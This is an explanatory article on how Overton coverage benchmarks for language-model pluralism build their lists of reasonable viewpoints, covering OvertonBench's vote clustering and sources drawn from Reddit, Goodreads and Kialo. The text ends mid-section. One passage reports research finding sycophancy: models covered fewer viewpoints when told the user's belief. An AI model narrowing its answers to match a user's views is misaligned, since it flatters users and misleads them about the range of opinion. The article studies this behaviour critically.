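# Who decides the set of reasonable viewpoints in Overton coverage benchmarks

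## What do Overton coverage benchmarks measure, and why do they need a list of viewpoints?

An Overton coverage benchmark tests how many of the reasonable viewpoints on a contested question appear in an answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the city should expand its car-free streets. People in the city commonly hold four positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions (such as for deliveries or disabled drivers), leave them as they are, or reopen them to traffic. The chatbot writes one paragraph in favour of broad expansion and one in favour of leaving the streets as they are. Its answer includes two of the four positions, so its coverage is 0.5.

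Writing down the four positions is harder than calculating the score from them. The list a benchmark checks an answer against is called its reference set, and the same answer can score quite differently against a different list.

Overton coverage benchmarks try to measure Overton pluralism, one of three ways that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position* for an AI system to accommodate disagreement among people. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole spectrum of reasonable answers to a question instead of settling on one. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from whichever perspective someone chooses for it, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

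A model can meet one of the three goals and fail another on the same question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works in and around this field, illustrates this with a question about car-free streets and a hypothetical population that splits 50, 30 and 20 percent between three positions. A model that gives each position at those same rates matches the population perfectly. But each reply contains only one of the three positions, so the model's coverage never rises above 0.33. A model that lists all three positions in every reply has full coverage, but its replies don't show the user which position most people hold.

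### What counts as a reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues start from a question x and the possible answers y to it. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds" would agree with it. A reasonable answer has to clear a lower bar: either the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive", or "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They add that further top-down restrictions may apply, and give safety as the example. The Overton window of a question is then the set of all its reasonable answers:

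W(x) = { y ∈ 𝒴 : (x, y) ∈ ℛ }

Here 𝒴 is the set of possible answers and ℛ is the set of question-and-answer pairs that meet the standard for reasonableness. A set of responses to x is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every potentially reasonable answer in the window W(x). A single long response also qualifies if it synthesises all of those answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it responds to questions in this way, that is, if M(x) = W(x).

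An answer is included if it has decent but unsettled evidence or if many people hold it, and it doesn't need both. The definition leaves open who may impose the top-down restrictions and how far those restrictions can go.

Sorensen and colleagues worry that a model which gives only one reasonable answer may choose it arbitrarily or with a bias. They cite studies in which chatbots gave confident but inconsistent advice that swayed users' judgements. They expect a range of answers to encourage deliberation instead.

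### From the definition to a score

Taken literally, M(x) = W(x) is all or nothing. A reply that leaves out one reasonable answer in twenty fails just as surely as a reply that leaves out nineteen. To get a graded measure, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, the paper that introduced a benchmark named OvertonBench, take the share of the window that the reply represents:

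Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}, with the sum running over every y in W(x)

The term |W(x)| is the number of viewpoints in the window. The expression 1{y ∈ M(x)} equals 1 if the reply represents viewpoint y and 0 if it does not. A model's overall score is the plain average over n questions:

Score(M, X) = (1 / n) × Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ), with the sum running from i = 1 to n

If the chatbot represents two of four positions on car-free streets and four of five on a second question, its score is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. Pooling the positions would give six of nine, or 0.67. This small difference arises because the average weights every question equally, so one position on a two-position question counts five times as much as one position on a ten-position question. Whoever decides how finely to divide the views on a question therefore sets how much each view counts toward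 the score.

The score counts every viewpoint on a question equally, however few people hold it, although a weighted version exists. The formula also does not penalize views outside the window, which a separate measure, validity, is meant to do.

Overton coverage benchmarks need a list of viewpoints because the number of viewpoints on it, |W(x)|, is the denominator of the coverage score. Without that number, a researcher can count the views in a reply, or ask raters which of two replies seems more diverse, but cannot tell how much either reply leaves out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues criticize earlier pairwise evaluations for this reason. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a paper on open-ended writing, avoids predefined categories by comparing a model's text directly with what individual people wrote. However, that approach serves distributional pluralism rather than Overton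 pluralism, and someone must still choose whose writing to collect.

### Two suggestions for building the window

Sorensen and colleagues sketch two ways to turn the definition into a test. In the first, researchers survey a population for answers to a question and group similar answers into clusters, for instance by meaning. Each cluster is a candidate for the window. The researchers then narrow the candidates by polling people again on which answers are reasonable, setting a minimum level of support, or applying some other top-down rule. Finally, they extract the separate answers from a model's response and compare them with the remaining candidates.

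In the second method, researchers instead list the unreasonable answers to a question, and an entailment model (a program that judges whether one text implies another) detects which reasonable or unreasonable answers a response implies. Unreasonable answers may be easier to agree on, but a list of them can only show that a response strayed outside the window. To calculate what share of the window the response missed, someone must also list the reasonable answers, because their number is otherwise unknown.

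In a passage about training models rather than testing them, the same paper mentions two cheaper options: sampling a model many times and treating the spread of its outputs as a simulated window, or writing the set of reasonable responses by hand. Benchmark builders have since tried versions of both. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the window is hard to describe in practice and that a method which relies on expert annotators may not scale. They ask researchers to justify each design decision and its assumptions.

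### How a description became a norm

The idea of the Overton window is about thirty years older than these benchmarks, and it was originally more modest. Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation could influence policy without contesting elections or voting on bills. He arranged the policies on an issue along a line from less free to more free, and observed that only one continuous stretch of the line was politically possible at any time. His colleagues gave the idea his name after he died in 2003.

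Lehman (2010), in *'The Overton Window'*, places a policy inside the window if officeholders believe they can support it and survive the next election, regardless of its merit. Russell (2006), in an early essay for the Mackinac Center, acknowledges that a policy outside the window may be the sounder one but will still fail. The Mackinac Center also acknowledges that false beliefs can move the window as easily as true ones, and cites the expectation of finding weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which helped build support for the war. In WNYC Studios' *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, Lehman, the Center's president, compared the window to gravity, which people can put to good or bad use but which has no purpose of its own.

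Sorensen and colleagues say in a footnote that they generalise this political usage. Their window holds answers to any question, rather than only policies, and an answer can enter on evidence alone, without public support. The larger change is that an Overton-pluralistic model is supposed to present everything in its window. Overton's window described which policies a politician could safely support, and nobody suggested that a politician should champion them all. An answer outside W(x) is also unreasonable by definition, whereas a policy outside the political window is unpopular for now.

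Some AI research still uses the Overton window purely descriptively. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, map the range of political views that a model will voice. They had more than two dozen models play extreme ideological characters and write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. The resulting windows covered from about 1 percent to 67 percent of the space, and the researchers stress that such windows are "descriptive, not prescriptive". They made no claim about which views a model ought to include, so they needed no list of such views. A coverage benchmark needs a reference set to specify the views that a model ought to include.

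The political window also moves. Russell gives the example of charter schools in Michigan, which no politician could seriously contemplate in the 1980s but which were well established some years later. A list of acceptable positions from the early 1980s would have left them out. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) object that Overton pluralism treats plurality as "a problem of listing", when lists go out of date and no one has settled what is reasonable, or for whom. They would have a model speak from social roles, such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate. This may well produce better answers in a hospital, but it seems to replace the list of views with a list of roles. Somebody still has to choose the roles, as they acknowledge when they describe role selection as a governance decision.

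### The decisions inside a reference set

Wu and Bodhwani point out that what a benchmark measures depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed. Someone also has to pick the questions and judge the answers.

Choosing the questions already requires judging which views are reasonable. A question belongs in the benchmark only if it has no correct answer in the sense above, and people disagree about which questions qualify. Some regard "Is nuclear power safe?" as settled, for example, and others do not. The wording of a question also affects which viewpoints come up. "Should the city expand car-free streets?" draws out positions on car-free streets, while "How should the city reduce traffic deaths?" would also bring in speed limits and policing.

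Someone then has to propose the views. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* describes three benchmarks that draw them from different sources. OvertonBench uses people's own judgements, PluralEval uses online crowd discussions, and work by Majer and colleagues uses book reviews. Researchers can also write the list themselves or ask a language model for it. In all these cases an early omission is hard to repair because, as Wu and Bodhwani note about preference data in general, respondents cannot choose a viewpoint they were never offered. The choice of source also determines whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani's survey found four eligible works on Overton pluralism, all of which used a single population as the reference. None built separate windows for different countries or social groups, though Wu and Bodhwani caution that their search was not exhaustive.

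Merging or splitting viewpoints also changes the score, even when people's opinions and the reply stay the same. The car-free streets reply argued for broad expansion and for the status quo, so it scored 0.5 against four positions. If an editor treats the two kinds of expansion as one view, the list shrinks to three and the same reply scores 0.67. If the editor instead keeps them separate and splits the status quo into two positions, one about trade for shops and one about access for people who cannot walk far, the list grows to five. If the reply mentions only the shops, it then covers two of the five and scores 0.4.

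Filtering the list can raise the score further. If researchers drop "reopen the streets to traffic" from the three-item list as too marginal, the reply scores a perfect 1.0. Sorensen and colleagues give no figure for "significant swaths", so researchers must choose the cut-off themselves. The filters they suggest can also give different results. Suppose 7 percent of residents want the streets reopened, but 60 percent consider that position reasonable. A filter that requires at least 10 percent support would remove the position, while one that requires a majority to consider it reasonable would keep it.

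The last decision is who judges whether a reply covers a view on the list. One option is an entailment model, which checks whether the text implies the view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead count a view as covered when most of the people who hold it feel that the reply represents them. This is a stricter test for a reply that gives a view one grudging sentence, since the text may imply the view without making those people feel represented. If a language model replaces the people, someone must also decide what to ask it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give several perspectives in one reply, reuses the OvertonBench questions and opinion groups with a model as judge. Under the original instruction, the judge assessed whether a single user would feel that the entire response represented their own view. The researchers thought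 this was a poor fit for replies that deliberately contain several views, so they rewrote the instruction. They present the result as an adjusted evaluation, not a direct replacement for the original benchmark.

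## What list results when survey participants supply the viewpoints?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built the reference set for OvertonBench from survey participants' votes on one another's opinions, without writing out the viewpoints in advance. Each viewpoint in the set is a group of participants who voted alike, rather than a written statement. A model covers a viewpoint if that group feels represented by the model's answer.

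### From 1,208 people to a table of votes

The researchers recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample, which was representative of the country by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, answered 60 questions that the researchers picked by hand from two existing collections. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, a study of perceived partisan bias in chatbots. The other 45 come from PRISM, a crowdsourced dataset, and range from "Is piracy theft?" to "Do you believe in God?"

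Each participant received three of the questions at random and completed the same tasks for each one:

1. They wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten opinions that other people had written.

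This produced 28,992 ratings. The votes define the viewpoints, and the ratings determine which viewpoints a model covers. The written opinions only give people something to vote on, because the clustering algorithm doesn't use their text.

The sample of 1,208 people, with three questions each, comes to only about 60 people per question. If 5 percent of the population holds a view, a random group of 60 will include at least one holder about 95 percent of the time. A view that 1 percent holds has only about a 45 percent chance of being represented in the group, and so of being able to enter the window, before any algorithm is applied.

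### The method behind the voting

The voting task comes from Polis, open-source software for large public consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups participants who vote alike (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). In 2015, facilitators in Taiwan used it to consult the public on whether and how Uber should operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation, and once the software had dropped everyone who cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

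Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people with similar votes sit close together. Finally, it groups people using a clustering algorithm called k-means, which places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

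This appealed to benchmark builders, probably because the software needs no knowledge of the topic and does no language processing. Small and colleagues also argue that a traditional poll with fixed questions could easily have missed much of the detail that emerged about Uber.

But they acknowledge that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, and that it handles narrow yes-or-no questions badly. OvertonBench has about 60 people per question, near that minimum, and many of its questions invite a yes or no ("Are there aliens?"). In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and left out any with fewer than 100 voters, a threshold that a typical OvertonBench question would not meet.

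### How OvertonBench turns votes into viewpoints

OvertonBench uses its own variant of the algorithm. It codes an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a neutral vote as 0. Unlike Polis, it leaves missing votes blank instead of filling them with averages, and it calculates the distance between two people only from statements on which both of them voted. A scaling factor then corrects for differences in participation:

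scaling(i) = √(d / dᵢ)

Here d is the number of statements on the question and dᵢ is the number on which participant i voted. Someone who voted on 15 of 60 statements gets a factor of 2. Without this correction, people who cast few votes would appear too close to the centre of the map and look more moderate than they are.

Leaving the gaps blank avoids inventing votes but leaves few votes to compare. If two people each vote on 10 of 60 statements at random, they will have fewer than two statements in common on average. Many participants may have overlapped on more statements, because ten votes was only the minimum and the earliest participants had few statements to choose from. But some of the distances that define the viewpoints are probably based on only a few votes.

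The algorithm also adjusts the number of clusters as it runs. It finds the person furthest from any cluster centre and starts a new cluster there if the distance exceeds a threshold. It merges very similar clusters and stops when there are no more clusters to add or merge.

How readily it splits and merges depends on four settings, and the researchers tried several values of each:

| Setting | Values tried |
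|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | 1, 3 or 5 people |
| Upper limit on the number of clusters | 10 or 20 |
| Threshold for treating someone as an outlier | 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 |
| Threshold for distance | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |

That makes 54 combinations. The researchers ran each one from five random starting points, for 270 runs per question, and kept the combination with the highest silhouette score.

The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, measures how well separated a set of clusters is. For each person i, it compares two distances:

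s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The term a is the person's average distance to the other members of their own cluster, and b is their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the person is much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, a score near 0 means they are about equally close to both, and a negative score means they are closer to the other cluster. By convention, a person who is alone in a cluster scores 0. The score for the whole clustering is the average of everyone's scores.

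Minimum cluster size is one of the four settings, so this statistic determines, for each question, whether one person's view can count as a viewpoint. Suppose 21 residents vote on car-free streets. Ten favour expansion, ten oppose it, and one wants to ban private cars altogether. Any two people in the same group of ten are at a distance of 1, and any two from opposite groups are at a distance of 4.

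If her votes place her at a distance of 4 from everyone, the average silhouette is 0.71 when she has her own cluster and 0.68 when she joins one of the groups, so the algorithm would list her view as a third viewpoint. If she agreed with more of the supporters' statements and was at a distance of 2 from them, the average would be 0.60 with a separate cluster and 0.73 if she joined the supporters, so her view would disappear from the list. A reply that satisfies only the supporters' cluster scores 0.33 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Her opinion about cars is the same in both cases, and the calculation does not depend on whether that opinion is reasonable or how many people elsewhere share it.

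Something similar seems to have happened on climate policy. To illustrate the benchmark, Poole-Dayan and colleagues show three clusters on a question about carbon emissions: 49 people who want strict rules, 3 who want regulation balanced against economic impact, and 8 who would let companies emit. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the 49, so it scores 0.33, or 0.82 if clusters are weighted by size. But their full results list four clusters for climate policy, and the weighted scores there imply 61 participants, which leaves one person for the fourth cluster. Including that person lowers o4-mini's unweighted score to 0.25.

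### How distinct are the clusters?

The average silhouette score across the 60 questions was 0.38. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe this as moderate separation with some overlap between neighbouring groups, which they expect from sparse voting data. The 0.38 is an average of the best scores from a search over many settings, so a typical run would have scored lower.

Their second check looks at how participants voted on statements from inside and outside their own cluster:

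| Author of the statement | Approve | Disapprove | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the voter's cluster | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Someone outside it | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

People rarely rejected a statement from their own cluster, but they rejected more than a third of the statements from outside it, so the clusters clearly capture some real disagreement. The researchers describe the rejection rate for outside statements as "nearly half the time", which is higher than their own figure of 0.377.

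However, the algorithm formed the clusters from these same votes by grouping people who voted alike, so higher approval within clusters is partly to be expected. A stronger test would form the clusters from some of the votes and check them against the rest, but the researchers don't report one.

The approval rate of 0.49 across clusters is harder to interpret, because it means participants endorsed about half of the statements from people who supposedly held a different viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have separated similar but distinct views, such as those of two groups that share much of their reasoning but reach different conclusions. But the algorithm may also have split some single viewpoints in two, and the voting rates can't show which happened. A split viewpoint would count twice in the score's denominator.

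The approval figure for a person's own cluster also leaves out one-person clusters, because they contain nobody else to agree with. The check therefore cannot show whether one-person viewpoints are coherent positions or the product of a few unusual votes.

### What the eight models scored

The models' average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek's V3 scored highest and Google's Gemma 3-27B scored lowest. Most differences between the models were small, and only Gemma's score differed from the average by a statistically significant amount. Weighting each cluster by its size raised the average across models from 0.39 to 0.48.

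All eight models date from late 2024 to April 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

A hypothetical model that satisfied exactly one cluster on every question would score 0.17, so the real models represented more than one view on average. The researchers also pooled the models, counting a cluster as covered if any of the eight had satisfied it. The pooled score was 0.69, so about three in ten viewpoints, averaged over questions, were not represented by any model.

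Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that current systems miss much of the Overton window. That may be right, but the shortfall also depends on the list of viewpoints. Some missing clusters may hold views that chatbots neglect, while others may be loose groups whose members wouldn't all feel represented by any single paragraph. The researchers treat 1.0 as the theoretical maximum, but the model that reaches it in their illustration is hypothetical. On the 15 political questions, no real answer satisfied every cluster, although o4-mini's answer on defunding the police satisfied 12 of 17.

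### How much of the list comes from the participants?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues use participants' votes to define the viewpoints because, they argue, votes reflect how people themselves understand and align with one another's views. They could instead have grouped the written opinions by similarity of meaning, tested them with an entailment model, or asked a language model to sort them. Any of these methods could have carried a model's biases into the benchmark, and the researchers would have needed further human checks to validate the results.

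They arrived at this position after trying other approaches. In an appendix on the project's history, first author Poole-Dayan recalls that the original plan was to have a language model generate the perspectives and an entailment model find them in chatbots' answers. The entailment model failed on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims. An earlier version of the benchmark, which they presented at a workshop, drew on 100 people and 30 questions. It grouped participants by whether they chose a predefined liberal, conservative or neutral stance. Poole-Dayan found this too coarse. She wanted groups fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that a majority view would split into many groups and dominate the score.

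Voting is a clear improvement on three fixed stances, because a participant can end up in a group that no researcher anticipated. Participants cast the votes, but an algorithm draws the boundaries between groups, and the researchers chose which settings to search and which statistic to maximise. The claim that the clusters come from participants "rather than being imposed by an external algorithm" is therefore overstated.

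The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, is more cautious. Its *Opinion Groups* states that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups in a conversation, and describes k-means as very limited in the patterns it can find, though predictable and easy to interpret. Gelauff likewise argues that the groups Polis reports are not necessarily the best representation of a conversation. He also found that outsiders can't reproduce the groups from the exported votes, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one. OvertonBench at least does not rely on a live grouping of this kind, because its researchers ran their own analysis of the votes, as Gelauff recommends to anyone who uses Polis.

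The length of the list depends partly on the maximum number of groups allowed. Polis never reports more than five groups, whereas OvertonBench allows up to 20 and averaged 9.6 on its political questions and 7.1 on the others. Under Polis's limit, the same people and votes would have produced political lists at most about half as long on average.

The researchers supplied some "seed" statements themselves, because the first people to answer a question had no earlier opinions to vote on. For the political questions, they used ten opinions per question from a pilot study with 100 Americans. They had no pilot answers for the 45 PRISM questions, so they asked a GPT model to write eight statements for each. To make these varied and realistic, they showed the model a pilot participant's answer to another question and told it to write in the same style and with the same values.

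Seed statements affect which disagreements the early votes can reveal. If the seeds on "Should women be mostly homemakers?" were all fairly moderate, two early participants who would have split over a blunter statement might vote identically and appear to share a view. Small and colleagues note that in Polis generally, early participants miss later statements unless they return, and early statements collect more votes. A seed can't become a viewpoint by itself, because only participants form clusters, and it can't influence what a participant writes on that question, because the writing comes first. Still, on three quarters of the questions, a language model wrote the statements the first participants voted on, even though avoiding model bias was one of the reasons for using votes. The researchers don't report a test of how much the seeds changed the clusters.

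The participants also voted just after reading eight AI-written answers to the question. Those answers may have changed some people's minds or made certain arguments more familiar, in which case the models slightly influenced the list used to test them.

### No one checks whether the viewpoints are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues wanted researchers to narrow down the candidate viewpoints after grouping them, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't describe doing this. They include every cluster from the selected clustering settings in the Overton window, and the unweighted score counts each one equally.

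The researchers did some filtering earlier by choosing PRISM questions that they thought could elicit several reasonable viewpoints and excluding those that require specialist knowledge. But a question with several reasonable answers can also have unreasonable ones. One of the 60 questions asks, "What is a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true?" If a few participants agreed on a theory that the evidence contradicts, and their votes set them apart from everyone else, a chatbot would lose points for leaving that theory out.

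The minimum cluster size could be five people on one question and one on the next, depending on which produced better-separated clusters, so it doesn't work as a support threshold. A fixed threshold of five people out of 60 would reflect a judgement that a view needs about 8 percent support to count as reasonable.

Participants supplied the viewpoints, and nobody validated them. One defence of this approach is that any filter would require someone to rule on other people's opinions, and the researchers wanted to leave the viewpoints to the participants. But the benchmark therefore measures coverage of the opinions in the sample, while its formula refers to reasonable answers.

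Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that belong to the reference set. OvertonBench's ratings can't measure validity because each participant judges only whether their own view is present. An answer that covered every cluster's view and added several baseless claims could still get a full coverage score.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people on opposing sides rate chatbots' political answers, makes the related criticism that the OvertonBench score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, although adding one may lose another group's approval and a longer answer is harder to read. This is true of the formula, but less clearly true of the measured scores. A participant whose view is given only one sentence out of twelve may lower their rating, and their cluster may then no longer count as covered.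 The ratings therefore provide some check on padding, although the question participants answered doesn't ask them to penalise it.

### A majority in the definition, an average in the calculation

The paper's definition of coverage requires a majority of a viewpoint's holders to feel represented, but the calculation instead requires their average rating to be at least 4 ("mostly represented").

The average is a stricter test than the majority rule. Ratings are whole numbers and stop at 5, so every rating of 3 or below needs at least one 5 to bring the average back up to 4. A group can therefore pass only if at least half of its members gave a 4 or a 5. But a group can fail even when most of its members gave high ratings. If 30 people in a cluster of 49 give an answer a 5 and the other 19 give it a 2, about 61 percent of the group feel fully represented, but the average is 3.84 and the cluster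 counts as not covered. Apart from groups that split exactly in half, the majority rule would give every model the same score or a higher one. The published range of 0.35 to 0.41 is therefore probably somewhat lower than the paper's own definition would produce.

This may also help explain the odd result that seven of the eight real models had weighted scores below 0.52, the score of a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest cluster on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large clusters, which makes it harder for an answer to reach the threshold. A few very dissatisfied members can pull down a large cluster's average even when most members are content, whereas a cluster of one passes if its only member gives a 4.

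Other researchers have adopted both the clusters and the averaging rule. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* averages a judge model's predicted ratings within the original groups of participants, so any flaw in those groups carries over to its results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the clustering procedure to AI agents that stand in for lawmakers, grouping them by their votes on a bill. It counts a group as covered by a compromise statement if the group's average rating of the statement reaches 3.75.

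## What list results when viewpoints are extracted from existing texts?

Several research groups now build their reference sets from the many opinions people have already posted on forums, review sites and debate platforms. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, by contrast, had to recruit 1,208 people to get viewpoints to test a model against.

Researchers usually collect what people wrote about a question, split the texts into single opinions, and cluster the opinions that make the same point. Each cluster counts as one viewpoint. Suppose someone on a city forum writes, "Close the high street to cars, let delivery vans in before ten, and fix the buses first." That comment contains three opinions, and each may go into a different cluster. If nine other people also complained about the buses, "fix the buses first" becomes a viewpoint on the list.

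These clusters group pieces of text by meaning, whereas OvertonBench's clusters group people by their votes. One commenter can therefore contribute to several viewpoints, and an item on the list may be a reason or an aside rather than a position on the question.

### Opinions from Reddit threads

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scoring method called PluralEval and a dataset for it called WildSCOPE. WildSCOPE contains about 1,200 threads from the Reddit communities AskEconomics, AskPolitics and AITA (where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong).

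PluralEval splits the comments in a thread into "atomic" opinions that each make one claim, clusters them, and summarises each cluster. The researchers then ask a model for, say, ten plausible opinions on the same situation in a single reply. A second language model judges which summaries the reply expresses. Recall, the share of summaries expressed, corresponds to coverage. Precision, the share of the model's opinions that match a summary, corresponds to validity.

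Precision can penalize a model unfairly, though, because a thread is a small sample of views. A sensible view that nobody in the thread posted lowers the model's precision as much as a baseless one.

The main finding concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When the prompt revealed what the user believed, models covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints and became worse at judging which viewpoints were popular. In one test on AITA threads, GPT-4.1 correctly identified which of two viewpoints had received more votes 77.4 percent of the time under a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt included a user's belief. These results seem fairly robust to flaws in the list because they compare a model with itself on the same list. An absolute coverage score would depend much more on the list's quality.

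The popularity figures can overstate support for an opinion, because each opinion inherits the vote score of the whole comment it came from. A cluster's popularity is the sum of its opinions' scores. If the comment about the high street gets 300 votes, "fix the buses first" also gets 300, even if readers only cared about the cars. Coverage is unweighted, so this doesn't affect it.

Mundada and colleagues described their checks on the list in replies to peer reviewers in February 2026, five months before the paper appeared. Human evaluators were asked which clusters captured distinct viewpoints rather than paraphrases, and they preferred the team's clusters to a rival method's 65.5 percent of the time. This shows that the method did better than its rival, but not how many duplicates remain.

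They also had two people check 100 of the judge model's decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80 percent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge was lenient and accepted a related but subtly different opinion as a match. The researchers argue that comparisons between models are still valid because the judge is lenient with all of them, but this is true only if it is equally lenient with each. A model that writes in generalities may well gain more from the leniency than one that makes precise claims.

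One reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers replied that a person can't judge coverage without first knowing every view in the crowd. This is reasonable, but anyone checking whether the list is complete has the same problem.

### Book reviews, by the sentence and as a whole

A viewpoint can also be a combination of opinions. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, tested models against both kinds of list, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they built the lists from 1,000 human reviews and set aside 500 more for comparison.

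The first list contains single aspects of the book that readers wrote about. A program split the reviews into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings, and each group counts as one aspect. For the second list, the researchers recorded how often each review touched on each aspect, then grouped reviews with a similar mix. They call these groups perspectives. The second list is arguably closer to what people ordinarily mean by a viewpoint, because a reader can love the prose and hate the ending, and neither aspect alone captures that view.

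The researchers had each model write 100 reviews per book, and counted an aspect or perspective as covered if it appeared at least once. In one setup, they gave the model a different persona for each review. These are the average results with personas, for small versions of the models:

| Source of reviews | Single aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
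| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

Both lists came from the same human reviews, but Gemini covered about 98 percent of the aspects and only about a third of the perspectives. The five models also rank in exactly the opposite order on the two lists, although some of the gaps in the middle of the second column are small.

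Covering an aspect is easy, because a single sentence in any one of 100 reviews is enough. Personas help a lot, presumably because a retired teacher and a teenage fantasy fan mention different things. Without them, Gemini's aspect coverage was only 71.8 percent. But to cover a perspective, a model has to write a whole review with the right mix of aspects, and the models kept producing similar mixes, so Majer and colleagues call the models' diversity of aspects "merely performative". Gemini's reviews with personas fell into an average of 1.64 of the five perspectives for each book, while the held-out human reviews fell into 4.88.

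The number of perspectives in the second list is arbitrary. The algorithm for aspects determines the number of groups itself and discards sentences that fit in none, but the researchers fixed the number of perspectives at five. Every book therefore has five, whether its readers disagreed in two ways or twelve, and missing one lowers the score by 20 points. Still, the human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives, so the models' low scores aren't simply the result of an impossible target. OvertonBench has no comparable figure for what a sample of people would score.

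The first list has a different problem. Its clusters can group sentences that share a subject but not an opinion. In one error that Majer and colleagues print, a reader who doubts that the book deserves its place on "Top Read" lists is grouped with readers who say it is definitely worth reading. A model might then get credit for covering the doubt by writing praise. GPT-4.1 could usually pick out a sentence planted from another cluster (72.4 to 94.6 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance), so most clusters are coherent. But sentences can share a topic more easily than an opinion, so the 98 percent probably overstates how many opinions Gemini covered.

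### Arguments from a debate site

On the debate website Kialo, users post short arguments for or against a claim, and the site arranges these arguments under the claim, so the text is already partly split into viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 of these arguments on 100 topics, with between 4 and 18 per topic.

One argument for giving everyone in the United States a right to basic healthcare is that it would save many lives, and one argument against is that it could cause a shortage of doctors. Many people could believe both, so these are reasons for or against a position rather than rival positions. A reply could also cover every item on a list of such reasons without stating any of the compromises people support.

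The arguments split almost evenly, with 373 for and 389 against, probably partly because the format invites arguments on both sides. The split doesn't show how many people support each side or how much evidence there is for it.

Reddit comments supply only the style. They came from the most relevant threads, with up to 100 of the highest-voted comments taken from each. For each Kialo argument, a program found the five most similar comments, and GPT-4o rewrote the argument five times, using one comment each time as a style guide. This produced 3,810 paragraphs of about 100 words. Human raters checked 100 of them and gave an average of 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original argument, but only 3.31 for the relevance of the Reddit comment to the topic, so GPT-4o must often have had to ignore the comment.

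PERSPECTRA tests whether models can recognise viewpoints in a text, rather than whether they produce them without being asked. In one task, models count the distinct opinions in a passage that mixes several. Nie and colleagues found that models systematically overestimate the number and misread concessions, where a writer grants a point to the other side before disagreeing.

A language model that splits viewpoints too finely when extracting a reference set would distort the coverage scores. However, some of the apparent overcounting may come from the test. Nie and colleagues give the example of the argument "DC has better characters", from a debate on whether Marvel's comic-book universe is better than DC's. GPT-4o's version of the argument opens by granting that Marvel might be better at team stories, so a model could reasonably count two opinions there, even though the answer key allows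 only one.

### Drawing a boundary instead of a list

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* draws a boundary around human responses instead of listing viewpoints. A program turns each response into an embedding, a series of numbers like coordinates on a map, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers measure the distance from each response to its 15th-nearest neighbour and take the median of those distances as a radius, ε. They draw a ball of that radius around every response. Together, the balls form the region of human responses, and the edge of that region is the boundary.

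Two scores follow, where H is the set of human responses, M is the set of model responses, and d is the distance from a response to the nearest member of the other set:

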